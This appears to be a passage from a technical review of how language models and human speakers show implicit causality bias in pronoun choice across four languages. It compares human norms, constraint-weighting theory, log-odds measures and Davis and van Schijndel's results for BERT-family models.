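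Ferstl, Garnham and Manouilidou (2011), in *Implicit causality bias in English*, had 96 people complete fragments such as "John liked Mary because..." online, covering 305 verbs. Goikoetxea, Pascual and Acha (2008) did much the same in Spanish, and also had people circle the person they meant. Mannetti and De Grada (1991) had people read finished Italian sentences like "John feared Michael because of the kind of person (he) is" and judge who was meant. The Italian sentences had no pronoun where the English has "he". Hartshorne and colleagues (2013) also had people judge finished sentences, in Chinese, but these had a written pronoun. They also contained invented words such as "sliktopoz", presumably so that only the verb could guide the answer.

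| Language | Verbs | What people did | Pronoun in the human task | What the models predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | from a list of 305 | completed a fragment | their own choice | overt pronoun before "was there" |
| Spanish | 61 of 100, those with a significant bias | completed a fragment | their own choice, nearly always omitted | overt pronoun before "was there" |
| Italian | 40 | judged who was meant | omitted | overt pronoun in the sentences people had read |
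| Chinese | 59 of 60 | judged who was meant | overt | overt pronoun in newly written sentences |

The "nearly always" in the Spanish row comes from a re-analysis by Hartshorne and colleagues. *Implicit Causality, Pronominal Form and Anaphora Resolution in Spanish* (Cristerna Román, 2020) reports that 97% of the completions in that re-analysis omitted the pronoun and 3% had an overt one. So in Spanish and Italian, the two languages in which the models hardly showed implicit causality, the human results are about omitted pronouns and the model results are about overt ones.

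### The words around the pronoun

The word that joins two clauses can reverse a verb's bias. After "Mary fascinated Peter because", people mostly continue with something about Mary, but after "Mary fascinated Peter and so", they mostly continue with Peter. With "admired", the pattern is reversed. *Implicit consequentiality bias in English* (Garnham, Vorthmann and Kaplanova, 2020) reports "and so" completions from 124 people for the same 305 verbs that Ferstl and colleagues had tested with "because", so a tester can look up each verb with either connective. A tester who scored "and so" completions against the "because" norms could wrongly conclude that a model had learned these verbs' biases backwards.

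If the first sentence ends in a full stop, people also have to decide what kind of continuation to write. *Implicit Causality-biases in humans and LLMs as a tool for benchmarking* (Kankowski, Solstad and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of explanations at around 60% after implicit-causality verbs and 20–25% after other verbs. The remaining continuations dilute the bias. For example, if 60% of the continuations after a verb were explanations, and 90% of those but only 30% of the rest were about the subject, the subject's overall share would be 66%.

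Kankowski and colleagues compared several models with people on this choice too. None of the models had the human preference for explanations, although the largest German one, with 6.4 billion parameters, came closer to matching people's choice of whom to mention after "because". A prompt that ends in "because" can't show whether a model prefers explanations, since an explanation has to follow.

Words after the pronoun also matter. In two questionnaire studies, *Forward-looking Effects in Subject Pronoun Interpretation* found that people's interpretation depended both on the verb and on whether the pronoun's own clause contained a second ambiguous pronoun. Davis and van Schijndel's English and Spanish test sentences end in "was there". This ending may well favour neither person, but it is an unnatural reason for admiring somebody, and the people whose responses produced the English and Spanish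 norms wrote their own endings. The English models showed the bias despite the ending, so it didn't hide the bias there, but it may have done so in the Spanish models.

### Continuing a story and interpreting a pronoun

People can give different answers about the same verb when the task changes only by a single pronoun. In one version, a production task, they read "John praised Bill." and continue the story, and the researchers record which man they mention next. In the other version, they read "John praised Bill. He ..." and continue from there, so they first have to interpret "he".

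Rohde and Kehler found in 2014 that English speakers chose the subject more often when they were given a pronoun. The increase was 16.8 percentage points after subject-biased verbs such as "infuriated" and 35.2 points after object-biased verbs such as "praised". The gap between the two kinds of verb therefore narrowed from 47.2 points in production to 28.8 in interpretation. Other researchers have found the same extra preference for the subject in Mandarin, German and Catalan.

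The usual explanation is that people writing about the previous subject are more likely to use a pronoun, and that readers take this into account. In terms of probabilities, all of them given the first sentence:

P(subject | pronoun) / P(object | pronoun) = [P(subject) / P(object)] × [P(pronoun | subject) / P(pronoun | object)]

The first ratio on the right is how much more likely the subject is than the object to be mentioned next. The second is how much more likely a writer is to use a pronoun for the subject than for the object. Suppose that after "John praised Bill" the next sentence is about John 30% of the time and Bill 70%, and that writers use "he" for John 80% of the time and for Bill 40%. The odds that "he" means John are then 3/7 × 2 = 6/7, so a reader who sees "he" should take it to mean John about 46% of the time, up from 30% before seeing the pronoun, even though the verb's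 bias hasn't changed.

*Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* tested four models on both tasks: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Llama 3.3 (70 billion), Qwen2.5 (32 billion) and OpenAI's GPT-4o. It used 271 verbs, each with a pair of men's names and a pair of women's names. Three of the four kinds of prompt required the model to choose between the two names, continue the text, or answer yes or no when asked whether the subject was meant. For the fourth, the researchers recorded the probability of "yes" instead of the answer.

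The results depended heavily on the prompt. Both Llama models showed the effect of the verb and the human-like difference between the tasks with the two yes/no methods. GPT-4o showed both only when it answered yes or no in words. Qwen showed the effect of the verb only in interpretation, and only when choosing between names. Sometimes the effect was reversed. In production, the smaller Llama preferred the subject more often after object-biased verbs, both when it chose a name and when it continued the text. Continuing the text matched people least well, even though it was the task people had done.

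The larger Llama with yes/no answers matched people most closely. The table gives differences in the share of subject choices, in percentage points.

| Difference | People | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-biased minus object-biased verbs, production | 47.2 | 19.4 |
| Subject-biased minus object-biased verbs, interpretation | 28.8 | 9.2 |
| Interpretation minus production, subject-biased verbs | 16.8 | 20.8 |
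| Interpretation minus production, object-biased verbs | 35.2 | 31.0 |

The model's shift between tasks is about the right size, but the verb has far less effect on it than on people. Some of that shortfall may arise because the two sets of figures cover different verbs. The human figures are Rohde and Kehler's, while the model figures also include verbs from the longer list by Ferstl and colleagues. If the added verbs have weaker biases, they alone would lower the model's average. The prompts also make the tasks less distinct. Only the interpretation task was supposed to include a pronoun, but in the production version of the yes/no question, the model had to judge whether "the pronoun of the next sentence" would refer to the subject, which already assumes there will be one.

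The norms that Davis and van Schijndel used differ in the same way. A model that fills the blank after "the man admired the woman because" has to choose both a person and a word for that person, as people do when they complete a fragment. Its task therefore matches the one behind the English norms. The Italian and Chinese norms come from interpretation, where people may favour the subject more, so a model could differ from those norms in its overall preference for subjects and still match people on the completion task. The change in preference from one verb to another is safer to compare than the overall preference, though in Rohde and Kehler's data this change also shrank by more than a third between tasks.

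### Omitted and overt pronouns

Italian allows subject pronouns to be omitted, and Carminati proposed in *The processing of Italian subject pronouns* (2002) that an omitted pronoun tends to refer to the earlier subject, while an overt one tends to refer to someone in a less prominent position, such as the object. In one set of sentences, Maria visits Vanessa in hospital, and then "she" either brings flowers, in which case she must be Maria, or is already out of danger, in which case she must be Vanessa. Italians read the second clause more slowly when an overt "lei" ("she") had to mean Maria, and when an omitted pronoun had to mean Vanessa. Carminati saw this as a processing preference, not a rule of grammar, because the slower versions are awkward but still grammatical. The preference about overt pronouns was the easier of the two to override.

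If overt pronouns also favour the object after "because", they conflict with implicit causality for half the verbs. For example, after the Italian for "The man frightened the woman because", the verb favours the man, but an overt pronoun would favour the woman.

Spanish speakers show the pattern less consistently. Alonso-Ovalle, Fernández-Solera and colleagues (2002), in *Null vs. overt pronouns and the Topic-Focus articulation in Spanish*, gave people pairs of sentences such as "Juan hit Pedro. He is angry", with and without the Spanish pronoun, and asked who was angry. People preferred the subject, Juan, when the pronoun was omitted but not when it was overt. Filiaci, Sorace and Carreiras (2014), in *Anaphoric biases of null and overt subjects in Italian and Spanish*, measured reading times in both languages. Omitted pronouns gave similar results in each, but an overt pronoun that referred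 to the subject slowed down only the Italians. *Microvariation in the division of labor between null and overt subject pronouns* also finds that the pattern is weaker in Spanish than in Italian, and connects this with Spanish speakers' more frequent use of overt pronouns in writing when they are still referring to the same person.

Clause order may explain some of the disagreement. Carminati's hospital sentences put the subordinate clause first ("When Maria went..."), whereas an implicit-causality sentence puts the main clause first. Cristerna Román reviews two studies by Chamorro and colleagues that tested speakers from Spain on sentences with the main clause first. The speakers clearly preferred the object as the referent of an overt pronoun and had no clear preference when the pronoun was omitted. But in a 2019 study by Contemori and colleagues, Mexican speakers showed no preference for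 the object with overt pronouns in either order.

Unlike these studies, Cristerna Román's work with Mexican Spanish speakers was designed to test how the verb's bias combines with the form of the pronoun. In the first experiment, people listened to short stories while looking at pictures of the two characters. Each story contained a verb with a strong bias or no bias, followed by "because" and an omitted or overt pronoun that could refer to either character. When the pronoun was omitted, people tended to look at the first-mentioned character, especially after subject-biased verbs. When it was overt, they looked at the second character after subject-biased verbs and the first after object-biased verbs, which is the reverse of what implicit causality predicts.

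In a second experiment, another group listened at their own pace to sentences in which the pronoun could refer to only one character. When the pronoun was omitted, people slowed down if that character was not the one the verb favoured. When the pronoun was overt, they did not slow down significantly. The reversal in where people looked needs some caution, because looking measures attention, which, as Cristerna Román points out, is not the same as final interpretation. But neither experiment found the usual effect of the verb with overt pronouns.

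The main evidence on the other side comes from Italian. Vender, Nardon and Venagli (2025), in *Topicality, accessibility, and causality in anaphora resolution*, asked 41 Italian speakers who was meant in causal sentences with and without an overt pronoun. The speakers consistently chose the person who made sense, whether the pronoun was overt or omitted. Their eye movements still showed extra effort when the form didn't suit that person, especially when an overt pronoun referred to the subject.

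This shows that Italians can interpret an overt pronoun in line with the causal meaning of a sentence, but not that they *expect* one there. A model's probability for a pronoun is closer to an expectation than to a considered interpretation. If so, the extra effort is the better human measure to compare with the model's probability, and it favours Carminati.

The same formula as before gives what people should expect, with "overt pronoun" in place of "pronoun". Suppose Spanish speakers go on to mention the subject 75% of the time after subject-biased verbs and 25% after object-biased ones, and use an overt pronoun for 2% of subjects and 6% of objects. Among the overt pronouns, the subject's share is then 50% after subject-biased verbs and 10% after object-biased ones. Changing the verb still changes the odds by a factor of nine, as it did before the pronoun's form was taken into account.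 But a tester who expected subject-biased verbs to produce a majority for the subject would report a failure.

Suppose instead that the form depends on how expected the person is, and that people use an overt pronoun in 1% of references to the person the verb favours and 9% of references to the other person. The subject's share of overt pronouns then becomes 25% after subject-biased verbs and 75% after object-biased ones, which reverses the pattern, as in Cristerna Román's first experiment. Overall, 3% of the continuations contain an overt pronoun, the same share as in the Spanish norms. This assumption has some support. Kankowski and colleagues note that early studies found no link between how expected a person is and the form used, but that more recent ones find that people use simpler forms for the expected person. That research compares pronouns with names, though, so it may not apply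 to the choice between an overt pronoun and none.

Spanish speakers could therefore know the biases and still show them strongly, weakly or backwards in their overt pronouns. The Spanish models showed almost no effect, which falls between the two invented cases. Which case is right doesn't affect Davis and van Schijndel's claim that the models had learned implicit causality, but it does affect their further claim that the models weigh it against pro-drop in a way that people do not. Norms made up almost entirely of omitted pronouns can't support that further claim.

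Researchers could check this directly with little effort. They could show Spanish speakers the same test sentences the models saw, ask them to fill the blank with "él" or "ella", and measure how much the choice changes with the verb. Letting a second group leave the blank empty would show how often people omit the pronoun in these sentences.

### Comparing verb by verb

Implicit causality is usually described in terms of two kinds of verb, but *Implicit causality biases and thematic roles in American Sign Language* stresses that the biases lie on a continuum, with some verbs close to the middle. Comparing two group averages can hide that a model gets the strongest verbs right and guesses at the rest, or that it has every verb in the right direction but at the wrong strength. Kankowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cai and colleagues in which ChatGPT had a much stronger bias than people,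 which a test of direction alone would count as a success.

Norms for hundreds of verbs allow a finer comparison, in which the tester checks whether the model's preference for the pronoun that refers to the subject rises with the percentage of people who chose the subject for each verb. The human measure has to vary with the strength of the bias. In a Chinese reading experiment, *Implicit Causality and Pronoun Resolution in Intersubjective Discourse Relations* found that sentences that went against the verb's bias became easier to read as the bias got weaker, while sentences that followed it were easy to read whatever its strength. Reading times for sentences that follow the bias would therefore be unsuitable for this comparison.

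The human percentages are estimates. If 30 people complete the fragment for a verb and 70% of them choose the subject, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 30), or about 8 percentage points, so a verb at 65% and another at 75% may not differ. A model can't be expected to reproduce differences that would disappear with another group of people. Correlating one half of the respondents' results with the other half's gives a rough idea of how closely a model could match the human results.

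Verbs are also not independent. Hartshorne and Snedeker argue in *Verb argument structure predicts implicit causality* (2012) that a verb's bias follows from the kinds of subject and object it takes. If so, ten verbs of one kind are weaker evidence than ten of different kinds, because a model that gets one verb of a kind right will probably get the others right too.

The people in the sentences also affect the results. Ferstl and colleagues found effects of gender in their norms. In German models that Zarrieß and colleagues tested in 2022, changing the names or genders had more influence than changing the verb type. Davis and van Schijndel used 14 pairs of nouns, each in both orders, which guards against this.

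Large public datasets for this kind of comparison exist for English and Spanish but not for other languages, according to *Implicit Causality*, a comparison of English and Vietnamese verbs. The Italian study published averages for four groups of verbs and individual scores for only some verbs. Davis and van Schijndel worked out most of the missing scores from the study's figures and gave the last two verbs their group's average. The resulting scores are good enough for sorting verbs into two groups, but they are a poor basis for comparing individual verbs.

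For a language without norms, a tester would do better to collect answers from a few dozen speakers, using the same sentences given to the model. Translating the English norms would not fill the gap. In *Who is likely to be rementioned?*, a study of Croatian, Košutar and Matić Škorić point out that the bias differs between languages in both direction and strength, even though researchers regard implicit causality itself as universal.

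## How one constraint can hide another

If the human comparison holds up, the verb guides Spanish speakers' choice of pronoun but hardly affects a Spanish model's choice in the same test sentences. A tester then needs an account of how constraints interact to tell whether the model lacks the verb constraint or another constraint overrides it. Linguists have been building such accounts since about 1990, mostly to explain the sounds of words.

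### Ranked constraints

In Optimality Theory, a grammar is a list of constraints in order of priority. *Optimality* (Prince and Smolensky, 1997) illustrates this with a sentence about the weather. English speakers say "it rains", although "it" adds no meaning, because in English the constraint that sentences need subjects has priority over the constraint against meaningless words. Italian has the same two constraints in the opposite order, so Italian speakers say "piove" ("rains").

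To find the correct form, a linguist compares all the candidates on the highest-ranked constraint, discards those that do worse than the best, and repeats this with the next constraint until one candidate is left. A candidate that loses on a higher constraint can't make up for it on lower ones. Prince and Smolensky call this strict domination.

Strict domination can hide knowledge completely. A young child may say "ta" for "bat" and still understand "bat" when an adult says it. Prince and Smolensky explain both facts with a single ranking that puts constraints favouring simple sounds above constraints favouring the stored form of the word. When the child speaks, the candidates are different pronunciations of one word, and a simple one wins. When the child listens, the candidates are possible meanings of the same difficult pronunciation, "bat". They all violate the simplicity constraints equally,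 so the lower constraints determine which meaning wins.

Testers can do the same with pronouns. If the candidates include omitting the pronoun, pro-drop can determine the outcome. Comparing only "he" with "she" can reveal the effect of implicit causality, because both violate pro-drop equally.

### Weighted constraints

Harmonic Grammar, the predecessor of Optimality Theory, gives constraints numerical weights instead of ranking them. A candidate's penalty is the sum of the weights of the constraints it violates, counted once per violation, and the candidate with the lowest penalty wins. Weaker constraints can therefore combine to outweigh a stronger one.

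Pater (2009) gives an example from Japanese in *Weighted Constraints in Generative Linguistics*. Native Japanese words avoid having two voiced consonants of the type b, d, g or z, and they avoid long voiced consonants. Loanwords can break either rule, as in "bobu" ("Bob") and "webbu" ("web"). But a loanword that breaks both, such as "doggu" ("dog"), can turn into "dokku". In Pater's analysis, changing a consonant carries a penalty of 1.5 and breaking either rule carries a penalty of 1. A single violation has a smaller penalty than the change, but the two violations in "doggu" add up to 2, so "dokku" has the lower total. No strict ranking of these three constraints gives this result, because a constraint that outranks each of two others also outranks them together.

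The maximum-entropy version, or MaxEnt, turns the penalties into probabilities:

P(x) = exp(−Σ wᵢ fᵢ(x)) / Z

Here wᵢ is the weight of constraint i, fᵢ(x) is the number of times candidate x violates it, and exp is the exponential function. Z is the sum of this exponential over all candidates, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Goldwater and Johnson (2003), in *Learning OT Constraint Rankings Using a Maximum Entropy Model*, fitted this formula to Finnish nouns, some of which have two acceptable genitive plurals. In one group of nouns, 70.7% of the examples in a large collection of texts had the more common ending, and the fitted model gave that ending a probability of 69.4%. A strict ranking in its original form can't represent such a split because it picks only one winner.

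MaxEnt is also the best match for a language model's output layer. The model computes a score, called a logit, for each token. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) describes how the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. If each logit is the negative of a penalty, this is the MaxEnt formula. *A Modular Architecture for Typologically Controlled Lexicon Generation* (Swain and Kumar, 2026) likewise describes MaxEnt as a softmax over weighted violations.

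The resemblance extends somewhat to how the model computes its logits. Transformers, the design behind BERT and nearly all current language models, build their output as a sum of contributions from many components. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that a single component can therefore easily change the difference between two logits by a fixed amount, much as a weighted constraint would. None of this shows that a model contains constraints, because an analyst who is free to invent penalties can write any set of logits as a sum of them.

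Davis and van Schijndel conclude that their Spanish and Italian models learned the wrong ranking of pro-drop and implicit causality. "Ranking" is a loose word here, because several of the models showed small effects of the verb. If pro-drop strictly dominated, the models would never put a pronoun in the blank, and the verb would not affect its probability. Weights can imitate a strict ranking only if they are far apart. When Goldwater and Johnson fitted MaxEnt to a strictly ranked set of vowel constraints from Wolof, a West African language, the two highest weights were 33.89 and 17.00. With those weights, a candidate that violates only the top constraint is more than 20 million times less probable than one that violates only the next.

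Pro-drop and implicit causality affect different choices, although the word "competing" suggests a single one. Pro-drop affects whether there is a pronoun, and implicit causality affects which pronoun it is. A stronger pro-drop constraint leaves less total probability for "she" and "he", so the difference between them shrinks, but it never changes which is more likely. Subject–verb agreement is closer to real competition, because the grammar and a recency bias can favour different forms of the same verb.

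### A worked example

Invented scores make the shrinking easy to see. Call the pronoun that refers to the object of the first clause the object pronoun, and the other one the subject pronoun. After an object-biased verb such as "admired", let the object pronoun score 2, the subject pronoun 1, and everything else, taken together, 0. The probability of the object pronoun is

e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.665.

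After a subject-biased verb such as "frightened", the two pronouns swap scores, and the probability of the object pronoun falls by 0.42 to 2.72 / 11.11 = 0.245. A test would easily detect a difference this large.

If we now add pro-drop by subtracting 4 from both pronouns' scores, the object pronoun's probability is 0.114 after "admired" and 0.042 after "frightened", a difference of only 0.07. The verbs affect the scores exactly as before, but the two pronouns together now have 16% of the probability instead of 91%.

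The log-odds between the pronouns, the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, do not change. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) shows in a short derivation that the probabilities' shared denominator cancels in the ratio, leaving only the difference between the scores. After "admired", that difference is 2 − 1 = 1 without pro-drop and (−2) − (−3) = 1 with it. After "frightened", it is −1 in both cases.

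The table also includes some other invented models. In those without implicit causality, both pronouns start from a score of 1.5 after every verb. Those with weak implicit causality use 1.58 and 1.42. The recency bias adds 3 to the object pronoun's score, since the object is the nearer noun.

| Constraints in the model | P(object pronoun) after "admired" | After "frightened" | Difference | Log-odds after each verb |
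|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit causality | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.42 | 1 and −1 |
| Implicit causality and pro-drop | 0.114 | 0.042 | 0.07 | 1 and −1 |
| Weak implicit causality | 0.486 | 0.414 | 0.07 | 0.16 and −0.16 |
| Pro-drop only | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Implicit causality and recency | 0.976 | 0.867 | 0.11 | 4 and 2 |
| Recency only | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0 | 3 and 3 |

Differences in probability alone cannot distinguish the model with pro-drop from the one with weak implicit causality, but the log-odds distinguish them easily. The model with implicit causality and a recency bias assigns the higher probability to the object pronoun after both verbs, yet its log-odds fall by 2 from "admired" to "frightened", as they do in the model with no recency bias.

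The formula always flattens near 0 and 1, so a given change in score moves a probability a lot when it is near 0.5 and hardly at all when it is close to 0 or 1. Hayes (2021), in *Deriving the Wug-shaped curve*, sums this up as "certainty is evidentially expensive". The same difficulty arose in *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgements in language models, where the probability of "acceptable" was below 0.1 for 59% of the test items. The shifts in probability were negligible, so the study compared logarithms instead.

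### When log-odds mislead

Some researchers use "log-odds" for a different quantity, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which compares one outcome with everything else. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), an investigation of competing objectives in Meta's Llama 2, uses this measure because it registers changes in probabilities near 0 or 1. A rise from 99% to 99.9999% adds 0.01 to the logarithm of the probability, but about 9.2 to the log-odds. The measure is a poor choice for Spanish pronouns, because "everything else" includes whatever appears when the pronoun is missing. In the worked example, it changes by 1.81 between the two verbs without pro-drop and by 1.08 with it. Comparing the two pronouns directly gives 2 in both cases.

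Even the direct comparison becomes unreliable when both probabilities are tiny. Probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.0001 give the same log-odds as 0.6 and 0.3, about 0.69. But if the model overestimates the smaller tiny probability by 0.0001, the preference disappears, and an underestimate of the same size makes it infinite. Either error would barely change the log-odds for 0.6 and 0.3.

We can expect errors in low probabilities. A model computes its logits from an internal state with far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, so it can't represent every possible set of probabilities. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* treats this limit, known as the softmax bottleneck, as one source of misjudged probabilities. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) argues that the limit is weaker than it appears, since even a very small internal state can, in principle, give the most probable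 token the right probability. But this does little to ensure an accurate probability for a pronoun far down the list. Spanish text also contains few overt pronouns in this position, so the model has had few examples from which to learn how their probabilities should differ.

A tester should therefore report the pronouns' probabilities along with their log-odds. *Beyond Patching* (2026) similarly adds the plain difference in probability where other tokens may take up much of the total. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) gives another reason to report the probabilities: they show how the candidates compare with the rest of the vocabulary, and so whether the model would ever produce them.

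The more serious problem is that constraints may not simply add. Subtracting 4 from both pronouns' scores assumes that pro-drop counts equally against both people. Evidence from Spanish speakers leaves this in doubt, because people may omit the pronoun more readily when it refers to the person they expect. Suppose pro-drop subtracts 5 for the person the verb favours and 4 for the other. After "admired", the object pronoun scores 2 − 5 = −3 and the subject pronoun 1 − 4 = −3. Both also score −3 after "frightened". The log-odds are then zero after both verbs, and the difference in probability is also zero, even though the verbs contribute as much as before.

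So flat log-odds do not prove that a Spanish model lacks implicit causality. Carminati's proposal that overt Italian pronouns tend to refer to the object is less of a problem. If that preference is equally strong after every verb, it shifts the log-odds toward the object pronoun by a constant amount, as a recency bias does, and the difference between verbs remains.

Phonologists have a way of checking whether two influences add. In Tagalog, a prefix that ends in a nasal can merge with the first consonant of the next part of the word, so that "maN" and "bigáj" give "mamigáj" ("to distribute"). How often this happens depends on the prefix and on the consonant. *A characterization of the grammars that satisfy Hayes’ Shifted Sigmoids Generalization* (2023) gives the frequencies for two prefixes and two consonants:

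| Prefix | Before k | Before b |
|---|---|---|
| maN | 99.3% | 91.6% |
| paN | 90.9% | 43.4% |

If the prefix and the consonant contribute independently to the score, we can calculate any one of these figures from the other three. The odds of merging are about 142 to 1 for the first prefix before k, 10.9 to 1 for the same prefix before b, and 10 to 1 for the second prefix before k. The odds for the second prefix before b should then be 10.9 × 10 / 142, or about 0.77 to 1. That is 43.4%, which matches the observed frequency to the last digit given. Hayes found similar patterns in several other languages, including Hungarian, French and Dutch.

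The same check would work for pronouns. Spanish speakers use overt pronouns more often when marking a contrast, so a tester could measure the log-odds after both kinds of verb in contrastive and ordinary contexts. If pro-drop counts equally against both pronouns, the verb should change the log-odds by the same amount in both contexts. Davis and van Schijndel's experiment allows a rough version of this comparison. Going by their published averages, the verb changes the log-odds in Italian BERT by about 0.3 both before and after they weakened pro-drop.

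### What each explanation predicts

A weak result can have causes other than missing knowledge or a competing constraint. The predictions below assume that the constraints add and that the probabilities are large enough to trust.

| Cause | Probability of a given pronoun | Change in log-odds between verbs | What should make the effect larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent constraint | Same after every verb | None | Only teaching the constraint |
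| Weak constraint | Small change, even where pronouns are probable | Small | Strengthening the constraint itself |
| Competing linguistic constraint | Small change, with both pronouns improbable | Normal | Weakening the competitor, or testing where the grammar relaxes it |
| Non-linguistic bias, such as recency | One pronoun favoured after every verb | Normal, but off centre | Removing the cue, for example by changing which noun is nearer |
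| Faulty measurement | Depends on the scoring or the wording | Unstable | A better measure, with the same model |

The human percentages are a demanding standard for judging whether a model's implicit-causality effect is normal. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compared the open model Pythia with people who had completed the same sentence openings. Words that three-quarters of people supplied had an average probability of only about 0.25 in the model. A model whose preferences are flatter than people's on ordinary sentences will probably also have a weaker implicit-causality effect, without any special cause. A model of similar size and design for a language without pro-drop may be a fairer standard, provided the verbs have similarly strong biases.

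Several causes can also be present at once. A Spanish model could have both a weak implicit-causality constraint and a strong pro-drop constraint. Weakening pro-drop would then raise the probability difference somewhat, but never to the English level, and the log-odds would have been small even before pro-drop was weakened.

Linguistic competitors should also vary more across languages than non-linguistic biases. Pro-drop should hide implicit causality in Spanish and Italian, but much less in English. A recency bias that comes from the model's design should appear in any language. The English and Chinese models did mostly favour the object, which is the nearer noun, though the verb still had an effect.

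### Whether a competitor can excuse any failure

It seems possible to explain any failed test by saying that the model has learned the rule but another constraint overrides it. If the explanation doesn't have to identify that constraint, no result could show that a model lacks knowledge.

Linguists faced this worry about their own theories. Pater quotes a critic imagined by Prince and Smolensky, who fears that numerical trade-offs would give "tremendous descriptive flexibility and no hope of principled explanation". Prince and Smolensky thought the concern well founded and adopted strict ranking to address it. Strict ranking is not available for language models, whose output layers add up numbers. *Equiprobable mappings in weighted constraint grammars* (Anttila, Borgeson and Magri, 2019) shows that whenever the constraints distinguish two input-output pairings, some choice of MaxEnt weights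 gives them different probabilities, so an analyst who can choose the constraints as well as the weights can describe almost anything.

Pater's Japanese example suggests a better safeguard. Native Japanese words support both the rule against two voiced consonants and the rule against long voiced consonants, independently of "doggu". The analysis of the loanwords combines these two rules without adding a constraint invented to explain the loanwords. Likewise, a tester should be able to identify a competing constraint in a language model without relying on the failure it is meant to explain.

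Pro-drop largely meets this requirement. Linguists had described it in detail long before anyone tested these models, and Davis and van Schijndel also counted pronouns in collections of annotated text. Pronouns made up 2% of the marked subjects in Spanish, 3% in Italian and 8% in Chinese. These counts are weaker support than the grammatical descriptions, because the Chinese figure is fairly close to the Italian one, yet the Chinese models showed the effect. The counts also describe the language, so the total probability a model gives to pronouns in the test sentences would be more direct evidence of how strongly it avoids them. Davis and van Schijndel proposed pro-drop as an explanation after seeing the mismatch, so the mismatch can't count as a successful prediction.

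The explanation therefore has to predict something new, including the direction of the change, which a vague appeal to "other features of Spanish" cannot do. If pro-drop is hiding implicit causality, weakening pro-drop in Spanish and Italian models should make the effect of the verb larger, and introducing it into English and Chinese models should make the effect smaller. The additive account predicts more specifically that the difference in probability will change while the log-odds between the pronouns stay about the same. If further training on overt pronouns also made the log-odds much more sensitive to the verb, the training would have done more than weaken pro-drop, and might have taught the model something about verbs.

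Some results must also count as evidence that knowledge is missing rather than hidden. If a tester weakens pro-drop until pronouns are probable, and the verb still doesn't affect which pronoun the model prefers, it is reasonable to conclude that the model lacks the constraint. Davis and van Schijndel concluded this about one of their Spanish models, RuPERTa, though they recommended further work on it.

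A defender could still suggest that pro-drop penalises overt pronouns more when they refer to the person the verb favours, which would also flatten the log-odds. This suggestion is legitimate because a tester can check it without overt pronouns. Spanish adjectives show gender, so after the Spanish for "The man admired the woman because", the continuations "estaba cansado" and "estaba cansada" (both "was tired") show which person is meant without a pronoun for pro-drop to penalise. If the verb affects which ending the model prefers, the model has the knowledge after all; if not, pro-drop cannot explain the missing effect.

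## Weakening the competing constraint: implicit causality in four languages

To test the pro-drop explanation, Davis and van Schijndel measured how much the verb affected the choice of pronoun in nine models, briefly trained each model further on text with pronouns added or removed, and measured the effect again. Adding pronouns made the effect larger in all three Italian models, as the explanation predicts. But the published averages suggest that pro-drop accounts for only part of the difference between the languages.

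### The first test

Each of the nine models was trained on text in a single language. The English models were BERT and RoBERTa, a later model with the same basic design as BERT but more training text. The Chinese models were versions of these two, the Spanish models were BETO and RuPERTa, and the Italian models were Italian BERT, UmBERTo and GilBERTo. All nine are masked models, because the large autoregressive models of the time were mostly English.

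Each verb had 28 test sentences, made from 14 pairs of nouns in both orders, such as "the man admired the woman because ___ was there". The Italian sentences kept the endings from the human study. Davis and van Schijndel recorded the probabilities of "he" and "she" in the blank and sorted them into subject pronouns, which refer to the subject of the sentence ("he" in the example), and object pronouns, which refer to the object ("she").

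Implicit causality predicts two effects. The object pronoun should be more probable after object-biased verbs than after subject-biased ones (the object effect), and the subject pronoun should be more probable after subject-biased verbs (the subject effect). Testing only one effect can mislead, as in the Chinese results for mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT that Davis and van Schijndel also tested. It gave the object pronoun a probability of 0.08 after object-biased verbs and 0.07 after subject-biased ones, a statistically significant difference in the predicted direction. But the subject pronoun was also more probable after object-biased verbs, at 0.08 against 0.06, so the model was just giving both pronouns more probability after those verbs. Davis and van Schijndel concluded that mBERT had no implicit-causality bias in any of the languages and left it out of the main comparison.

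They tested for two effects in nine models, before further training and after each of two kinds of further training, which made 54 significance tests. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about three of the 54 would be significant by chance even if no model had any bias. They therefore divided 0.05 by 54 and counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.0009.

The stricter threshold does not correct for the overlap between sentences. The 28 sentences with "admired" largely repeat one observation about that verb, and the narrow confidence intervals suggest that the tests counted each sentence as a separate observation. If so, a significant result is weak evidence that the effect would hold for other verbs, and the effect sizes are a better guide.

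The table gives the average probabilities before any further training.

| Model | Training text (billion tokens) | Object pronoun after object-biased verbs | Object pronoun after subject-biased verbs | Subject pronoun after object-biased verbs | Subject pronoun after subject-biased verbs | Significant effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English BERT | 3.3 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.26 | both |
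| English RoBERTa | 30 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.43 | both |
| Chinese BERT | 5.4 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.22 | both |
| Chinese RoBERTa | 5.4 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.12 | both |
| BETO (Spanish) | 3 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.05 | object |
| RuPERTa (Spanish) | 3 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 | neither |
| Italian BERT | 2 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.11 | subject |
| UmBERTo (Italian) | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.009 | 0.02 | both |
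| GilBERTo (Italian) | 11 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.22 | subject |

Changing the kind of verb shifts the object pronoun's score by 0.20 in English BERT but by 0.02 in Italian BERT. The amount of training text does not explain the difference, since BETO was trained on nearly as much as English BERT and GilBERTo on over three times as much.

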